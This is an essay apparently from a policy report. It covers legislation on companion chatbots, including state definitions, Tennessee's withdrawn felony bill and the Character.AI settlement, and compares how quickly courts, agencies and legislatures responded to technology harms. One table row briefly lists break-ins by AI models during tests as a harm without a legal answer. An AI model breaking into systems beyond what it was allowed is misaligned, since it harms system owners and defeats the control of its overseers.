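| New York | November 2025 | Covered if it shows all three behaviours | Doubtful | Excluded |
| California | January 2026 | Covered | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Washington | January 2027 | Covered | Probably covered | Excluded unless it forms an emotional relationship |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Covered | Probably covered | Probably excluded |
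| Nebraska | July 2027 | Covered unless it is part of another app | Probably covered | Excluded |

Even the customer-service exclusion is unclear in some cases. Before California's governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that it might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. Suppose a stranded passenger spends an hour telling an airline's bot about her dying father, and it answers kindly. The airline uses the bot only for customer service, but the passenger does not, and the statute does not specify whose use counts.

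General assistants matter most, because many of the people in the lawsuits against OpenAI were using one. Adam Raine's parents, for example, say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Legislators had companion apps in mind, and their definitions are least certain for general assistants, which far more people use.

Even when a chatbot meets the definition, its users may not get every protection. In California, the extra duties towards children apply only when the company "knows" that a user is a minor, the narrowest of the three standards that Gluck compares. A company that never asks users' ages may not know which of them are minors. Oregon's duties begin when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor. Colorado went further and required companies to estimate users' ages, as the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) explains. Remedies also differ, since an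 injured Californian can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while in Nebraska only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### Tennessee's felony that became a study

The version of Tennessee's Senate Bill 1493 that passed does not regulate chatbots. Critics warned that the bill would make ordinary conversation with a chatbot illegal, and they were nearly right about the version first introduced.

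The original text of Tennessee's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a crime to knowingly train AI to do any of eight things, including encouraging suicide, providing emotional support "through open-ended conversations", acting as a companion, and simulating a human being in voice or mannerisms. The offence would have been a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder, with a prison term of 15 to 60 years. An injured person could also have claimed $150,000 without proving the size of the loss.

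The drafters copied California's definition of a companion chatbot almost word for word, including its exclusions for customer service, video games and smart speakers. The exclusions would have had no effect, because they narrowed the term "artificial intelligence chatbot" but the crime applied to training "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined to include chatbots and any other machine that makes predictions or decisions from data. The airline's bot would still have counted as artificial intelligence, so an engineer who trained it to comfort stranded passengers might have faced prosecution.

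On 23 April 2026 the Tennessee Senate replaced the whole bill with a plan for an advisory council on AI. According to LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026), the House replaced that plan the same day with a study by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body. FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026) records that the Senate agreed by 26 votes to 4 and that the governor signed the bill on 22 May. The enacted version requires TACIR to report by 31 January 2027. It creates no crime and gives AI companies no duties.

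TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) describes the task as finding out how large the risks are, how they arise and which safeguards would work. It also notes that Tennessee passed only one bill that year with a rule for chatbots. That bill bars them from presenting themselves to the public as qualified mental health professionals. Healthcare Law Insights considers it more measured than the felony proposal because it deals with harmful conduct that is easy to define.

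### How wide to draw the line

A narrow definition makes it fairly clear which products the law covers. A developer in New York can go through the three behaviours with an engineer and check whether its product has them. But the developer can also remove one behaviour to fall outside the definition, and the list describes the companion apps of 2025. If the next popular companion earns people's trust in some other way, New York will have to amend its law to cover it.

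A broad definition still applies after such changes, and may cover more systems each year without legislators voting to amend it. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that whether a chatbot meets California's definition does not depend on its purpose, and expects a growing share of chatbots to qualify as their abilities expand. A tax-advice bot that could not hold a friendly conversation in 2025 may be good at it after its developer switches to a better model, even if the developer never intended to make a companion chatbot.

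How much this matters depends on what the law requires. If California's definition covers a harmless tutoring program, the company must add a notice and write a protocol for users who mention suicide. Tennessee's first draft attached a long prison sentence to much the same wording. A loose definition is acceptable for a light duty but not for a serious crime, though under the rule of lenity a court would probably have read Tennessee's narrowly anyway.

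Legislators often start with a broad definition and then list exclusions. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) had eleven exclusions when it passed the House, including one for characters in theme parks. The General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) added a twelfth for features inside other software, but kept chatbots on social media within the law. Nebraska's version of that exclusion makes no exception for social media chatbots.

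Each exclusion is itself a definition and can be flawed in the same ways. Nebraska excludes chatbots designed for "a narrow and discrete topic". That might exclude a diet-coaching chatbot that talks only about food, although it could seriously harm a teenager with an eating disorder. The House version of Colorado's bill excluded single-topic chatbots only if they could not produce sexual content or discuss suicide and self-harm. Washington's rules on self-harm include eating disorders.

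Hawaii's legislators chose the narrow approach at the last stage. A committee of both chambers replaced the term "conversational artificial intelligence service" in their bill with "AI companion", and defined it much as New York does, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026).

### Three ways to keep a definition current

*Technology-neutral wording* describes a result, regardless of the machine that produces it. Britain's 1994 definition of a pseudo-photograph worked for AI images three decades later because it depended only on whether something appeared to be a photograph. California's phrase about social needs takes the same approach to chatbots. Anyone can see whether a picture looks like a photograph, but there is no agreed way to tell whether software can meet a social need, so companies will have to guess until a court rules.

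Legislators can instead let *an agency update the definition*. The European Commission may change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and add uses to the high-risk list, unless Parliament or the Council objects. This is much quicker than passing a new law, and it works well for numbers and lists. But it would not have fixed the original omission of general-purpose models. The 2021 draft left them out because it classified everything by use, and it let the Commission add high-risk uses only within the eight listed areas. The Commission faces a similar limit with the Digital Markets Act's list of services.

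In the United States, an agency needs clear authority to define a statute's terms, and state legislators do not always grant it. Gluck notes that Washington's extra protections apply to chatbots "directed to minors", but the legislature did not define the phrase or authorise an agency to define it.

An expiry date pressures legislators to revisit a definition, because the law lapses if they do nothing, but they may still let it lapse. Three surveillance powers linked to the Patriot Act expired in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew them. Some people welcomed this, but if a chatbot law lapsed, companies could drop their suicide protocols even though no legislator had voted to allow it.

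A *review date* avoids that danger but puts less pressure on legislators. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to reconsider the high-risk list every year and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. Tennessee's legislators will receive their study in January 2027 but don't have to act on it.

For companion chatbots, the most promising approach is probably for legislators to write a core definition based on how people can use the system, and for an agency to control the exclusions. The agency could then close a gap like Nebraska's in months, while legislators would still decide how far the law reaches. This would work only if the agency's staff understood the products and could resist companies seeking exclusions for themselves.

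### A new name for the old definition

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, explains that the order did not change the legal definition. A president cannot rewrite a statutory definition by executive order. A chatbot company therefore has the same federal duties as before, whatever agencies call its product.

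The new name could still cause confusion in other documents that use it. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. If a government contract banned "Super Intelligence" without defining it, the supplier might not know whether the ban covered only that kind of AI or also ordinary software such as its spam filter.

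## Which route reached harms sooner, and what speed leaves out

Even a well-drafted definition of a companion chatbot does not help people who were harmed before the law took effect. Courts, agencies and legislatures have all closed gaps in older laws, but which was quickest depends on the dates compared.

Each episode has up to four dates:

- The *first harm* is the earliest injury that anyone has reported.
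- The *first answer* is the earliest ruling or statute that treats that kind of harm as covered, even provisionally.
- The *usable date* is the day from which an injured person, or a prosecutor, can rely on the answer.
- The *first result* is the first payment, settlement or binding order.

A court's answer can usually be used at once, while a statute may take months or years to come into force. Episodes with no answer by 5 December 2026 are listed as "not yet", along with the time that has passed. Some EU laws began as general reforms with no first victim, so their time is measured from the official proposal.

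### From a death to a settlement

Sewell Setzer died on 28 February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Judge Conway let the product claims proceed on 21 May 2025, about 15 months after Setzer's death. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect 20 months after his death, and California's took effect 22 months after it.

The settlement became public on 7 January 2026, six days after California's law took effect. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that it covers Character.AI, its two founders and Google. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) quotes the filings as describing only a settlement "in principle". JURIST reports that the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the lawsuit. The filings did not disclose the terms,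 according to The Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026), so the date of any payment is unknown.

The court's ruling therefore came about seven months before California's statute took effect, but the settlement came at about the same time as the statute.

Garcia's timing may also have mattered. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 and said it wanted to sell itself under court supervision. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with unproven injury claims usually rank behind its secured lenders. A family that sued today with the same complaint might recover little from Character.AI, even if every judge agreed that its app was a product. Conway's willingness to treat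 Google as a component maker might help such a family more, because Google can pay.

### The other episodes

The table applies the same clock to the other gaps and groups them by route. A dash marks an unknown date.

| Episode | Clock starts | First answer | Usable from | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | | | | |
| AI voices in robocalls | Jan 2024 | FCC ruling (18 days) | Same day | $1 million from a carrier under older rules (7 months) |
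| ChatGPT as a search engine, EU | Oct 2025, when OpenAI reported its user numbers | Designation (10 months) | End of Dec 2026 | Not yet |
| **Court** | | | | |
| Chatbot and a boy's suicide | Feb 2024 | *Garcia* (15 months) | Same day | Settlement (22 months) |
| Rent-setting software | Oct 2022 | Ruling for tenants (14 months) | Same day | Settlements of over $141 million (about 3 years) |
| Crimes invented by chatbots | 2023 | *Starbuck* (about 3 years) | Same day | Not yet |
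| Lyrics recited by ChatGPT, Germany | Nov 2022 at the earliest | *GEMA* (up to 3 years) | Appeal pending | Not yet |
| Wiretapping | June 1928 | *Katz* (39 years) | Same day | Conviction reversed, same day |
| **Redefinition** | | | | |
| AI sexual images of children, California | Dec 2023 | Amended definition | Jan 2025 (13 months) | — |
| Software as a product, EU | Sept 2022, proposal | 2024 directive | 9 Dec 2026 (over 4 years) | Not yet |
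| Cable television | June 1968 | Copyright Act (8 years) | Jan 1978 (9½ years) | — |
| Stolen aircraft | March 1931 | Amendment (14½ years) | Sept 1945 | — |
| **New duty** | | | | |
| Companion chatbots | Feb 2024 | New York's law | Nov 2025 (20 months) | — |
| Rent-setting software | Oct 2022 | State laws (3 years) | Jan 2026 in California | — |
| Forged nudes of adults, US federal law | 2019 or earlier | Take It Down Act (over 5 years) | May 2025 for the crime, May 2026 for removal | Guilty plea, April 2026 |
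| Grok's altered photographs | Dec 2025 | English offence (under 2 months) | Feb 2026 | — |
| General-purpose AI models, EU | April 2021, proposal | AI Act (3 years) | Aug 2025 (over 4 years) | — |
| Piano rolls | 1888 | Copyright Act (21 years) | 1909 | — |
| Computer hacking, UK | 1985 | Computer Misuse Act (5 years) | Aug 1990 | — |
| **No answer** | | | | |
| Shooting allegedly planned with ChatGPT | April 2025 | Not yet (20 months) | | |
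| US publishers losing readers to AI answers | 2025 | Not yet (over a year) | | |
| Break-ins by AI models during tests | Summer 2026 | Not yet (under 6 months) | | |

The table omits disputes over AI authorship because refusing someone a copyright is not an injury in the same sense as the harms it lists, though Jason Allen, who was refused one, would disagree.

The agencies acted fastest but gave injured people the least. The FCC needed only 18 days, yet none of the penalty money went to the voters who received the calls. ChatGPT's designation gives its users no general right to compensation.

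Two courts first ruled after 14 or 15 months, and money or a settlement followed in both cases. But both rulings came at the pleading stage, so neither provided a remedy itself. In the other recent cases, courts took up to about three years to rule.

Among legislatures, size seems to have affected speed more than the choice between redefining a term and creating a new duty. California rewrote its definition of child sexual images in about a year, and New York's chatbot law took effect within two years. Congress and the EU needed more than four years for each of their recent laws in the table. But the states took three years to act on rent software, and Congress responded to the composers' 1908 defeat within 13 months, although composers had been losing for two decades by then. England's two-month figure is misleading because Parliament had passed that offence earlier.

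These episodes are not a random sample, since cases the old law handled without fuss attract little notice. That can make the law look slower than it is. Averaging only the finished cases would have the opposite effect, because it would leave out the unanswered cases, whose waits are still growing.

Counting first answers also favours courts that rule early, even if a higher court later disagrees. Amazon won an order against Perplexity's shopping agent four months after suing and lost it five months later. A settlement ends one family's wait but sets no precedent, so the next family still has to argue whether a chatbot is a product.

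### Federal attempts to stop state laws

State legislatures passed some of the quickest statutes in the table, and the Trump administration has been trying to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

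EPIC, the privacy group behind New Jersey's chatbot bill, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has fought each federal attempt to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president acting alone can't, because the power to override state law (*pre-emption*) has to come from the Constitution, a treaty or an Act of Congress. Its claim about agencies is slightly too broad, because an agency's rule can override a state law if Congress gave the agency that authority. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves whether Congress did.

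States can also change the laws that the administration targets. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal in July that singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" after Colorado had already repealed it.

Congress could block state laws more securely. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as blocking state laws "targeting the development of AI models". California's and New York's chatbot rules would probably have survived, since they concern how a company runs a chatbot. Tennessee's original bill would not have, because it made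 some kinds of training a felony. Ordinary product liability law would also have had a good chance of surviving, because it applies to products in general, but a company might have argued that a claim over how it trained its model was an attempt to regulate development.

That draft has lost support. None of the three main proposals now before Congress for regulating advanced AI, including Trahan's, would override stronger state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, though a federal standard could follow.

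The federal government can also support a company that challenges a state law on other grounds. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", with penalties of $500,000 per violation, took effect on 1 August 2026, seven months after users began altering photographs with Grok. xAI sued five days before that date, arguing that the ban violated free speech. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The judge declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains. xAI has appealed.

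Federal opposition has so far added uncertainty and legal bills but has not removed any of the laws in the table. A company deciding whether to build an age check for Colorado by January may still be tempted to wait.

### How often Congress answers a court

Legal scholars have tried to measure how often and how fast Congress responds when it dislikes the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. In 1991 William Eskridge of Yale identified 121 Supreme Court decisions that Congress had overridden between 1967 and 1990, far more than most scholars had expected. He counted a statute as an *override* if it rejected the Court's reading or would have changed the result of the case or of later ones.

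*Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) extended the search by 21 years. The original study had relied on congressional committee reports. Christiansen and Eskridge improved the method by also using a legal database to check the later history of every Supreme Court decision from the period. They found 286 overrides of 275 decisions.

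The median override came 4.64 years after the decision. The average was 11.39 years, but a few very old cases distort it, including an 1806 decision overridden by a 2005 statute. When Congress mainly wanted to correct what it saw as a misreading, the median was just under two and a half years. Compared with these medians, Congress was quick to help the composers, slow over cable television and very slow over aircraft.

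These figures cover only the decisions that Congress did override, and most are never overridden. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* puts the usual share at under 10%. If that is right, Congress overrides fewer than 5% of decisions within about four and a half years. Many of the others presumably suit Congress, but somebody who has just lost in the Supreme Court still can't use the median to predict when, or whether, Congress will override the decision.

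Overrides have also become rarer. Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, counted an average of 12 per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 from 1991 to 2000 and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. He blames growing partisanship, which makes it hard for the two parties to agree on a correction.

Christiansen and Eskridge disagree with Hasen about the 1990s. They found that Congress overrode 86 decisions between 1991 and 1999, more than 20 per Congress, and call the decade a golden age. Hasen had relied on committee reports, which had become a poor guide to overrides by then. Both sides agree that overrides fell sharply in the 2000s. The 2014 study found 104 in the 1990s and 28 in the following decade, though its database can take several years to flag a new one. Partisanship was already growing in the 1990s, when overrides were frequent, so it cannot fully explain the decline. *The Conscious Congress*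 (Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo, 2015), a reply to Hasen and a co-author, attributes much of the decline to a change of agenda. Congress turned to national security and benefit programmes, where courts play a smaller part, and spent less time revising the statutes that courts interpret most.

AI has returned to Congress's agenda, so by that account overrides could recover. If Hasen is right, an AI bill would need either support from both parties or one party in control of Congress and the presidency, and the midterms have ruled out single-party control until at least 2029.

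Congress helps some groups more readily than others. Christiansen and Eskridge found that a federal agency was noticeably involved in 70% of the overrides, and that Congress sided with the agency in three-quarters of those. Very few overrides helped poor people or prisoners. Christiansen and Eskridge expected agencies to update old statutes while Congress was inactive, and thought the Supreme Court would usually let them, but ten years later *Loper Bright* made that much harder.

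Even a successful override may not take full effect at once. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports research, co-authored by the law professor Brian Broughman, showing that courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden. It recommends that judges start with the statute's text rather than an earlier court's summary of it.

### Past and future victims

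A court ruling and a statute can help different people. Suppose two boys in Fresno suffer the same harm from the same companion chatbot, one in 2024 and the other in February 2026. California's chatbot law doesn't help the first boy because it was not yet in force. His family needs a court to decide that product liability or negligence law already covered the app. The second boy can use those laws too, and if the company also broke the chatbot law, he can claim at least $1,000 per violation without arguing over whether the app is a "product".

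The first boy would have had no claim if California had relied only on the statute, much as White-Smith never collected on its two songs. But the courts alone would not have imposed a specific duty on the company to write a suicide protocol before the second boy opened the app.

Applying a ruling to past events can seem unfair to the company, which may object that nobody called an app a product when its app launched. The objection is strongest in criminal law, as in *McBoyle*. It is weaker in a civil case like Garcia's, because companies already had a general duty to take reasonable care. Still, a company can't retroactively buy insurance against a liability it did not expect.

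Statutes normally apply more widely than court rulings. Judge Conway's ruling binds no other judge. Even a federal appeals court binds only the courts in its own region, and the Supreme Court leaves most disagreements between regions unresolved. The EU's directive will cover 27 countries if they all adopt it.

The cost of suing also limits whom a court can help. American lawyers often take injury cases for a share of any payment, so they look for serious harm and a defendant with money. Tenants with small losses can share the cost of one large lawsuit. Someone a chatbot upset for a week probably won't find a lawyer. When an attorney general enforces a statute, victims pay nothing, but in Nebraska they also have no right to sue if the attorney general decides not to act.

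### Should judges bring old statutes up to date?

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, thought courts should do more to update old laws. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), he argued that legislatures find it easier to leave old laws alone than to revise them, so a statute can stay in force after it has lost majority support. He proposed letting judges treat an outdated statute much like an outdated precedent. If it no longer fitted the surrounding law and probably would not pass today, a court could change or discard it, and the legislature could restore it by passing it again. Calabresi believed judges already did something similar through strained interpretations, and he preferred that they do it openly.

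The override studies support what he wrote about inertia. Congress was slow to add aircraft to the theft law, although the correction took one word and a definition.

But the recent court successes in the table didn't require Calabresi's power, because they concerned categories that judges already define. Where a statute's wording was the obstacle, a judge often could not have made the best repair. The Supreme Court could have counted piano rolls as copies in 1908, but only Congress could add the two-cent licence that protected smaller roll makers. Judges can also be as slow as legislators. The Supreme Court took 39 years to abandon its own view of wiretapping. And *Loper Bright*, which treats a statute's meaning as fixed, leaves federal judges little room to do what Calabresi proposed.

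### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made a different case against special legislation in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). He compared internet law to a course on horses. Many cases involve people who buy horses or get kicked by them, but he thought a student would learn more by studying contracts and torts. He also warned that legislators who write special rules for a technology they barely understand will make mistakes. He preferred clear general rules that let people make their own bargains.

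The tenants' lawsuits are good evidence for this view. They relied on an 1890 statute, and many landlords had agreed to settle before California's special law on pricing algorithms took effect. Garcia also used general law. Tennessee's first chatbot bill is the kind of mistake Easterbrook feared.

General law failed elsewhere, though. It did not cover the Prestel hackers or, in California until 2025, many AI-generated sexual images of children.

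Lawrence Lessig, then a Harvard law professor, replied to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He argued that the internet had taught lawyers a general lesson, that software design can control people's behaviour as effectively as a law. One of his examples was keeping pornography from children. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website cannot detect this unless somebody designs a way to do it. A legislature may therefore need to require a design change.

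That argument fits Character A.I.'s missing age check. An award of damages gives a company a reason to add an age check, but only after someone has been hurt. Colorado's duty to estimate ages, which begins in January 2027, applies before anyone is hurt and to every chatbot the law covers. California's rule is much weaker because it depends on what the company already knows. Lessig showed why a special law might be necessary, but Easterbrook doubted whether legislators would write a good one.

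### Leaving new rules to legislatures

The best reason to wait for a legislature is accountability rather than speed. Voters can remove legislators who make a bad choice, whereas federal judges serve for life. A legislative committee can also hear from people outside any lawsuit, such as the owner of a bakery that bought a chatbot, and can choose a starting date that gives them time to prepare. Judge Mehta relied on this division of labour between courts and legislatures when he dismissed the publishers' cases against Google.

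The table shows that waiting for a new statute need not take decades, at least in the states. But it also shows that people whose problem attracted no sponsor were left waiting. American publishers still have no new statute, and the owners of stolen aircraft waited more than a decade for one.

Waiting is easiest to defend in criminal law, where people need fair warning. When the dispute is about compensation, a legislature can still respond if a court gets it wrong. Christiansen and Eskridge therefore suggest that in close cases under a statute, judges should favour the side with less influence in Congress, because a powerful loser can ask Congress to change the law and a weak one usually cannot. In a close Section 230 case, that would mean ruling for someone whom a chatbot had falsely accused of theft, and leaving the AI company to ask for an exemption. The suggestion would suit most people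 who sue OpenAI or Google. It would be harder to apply when an insurer sues a small app developer, since the judge would have to guess which side Congress was more likely to listen to.
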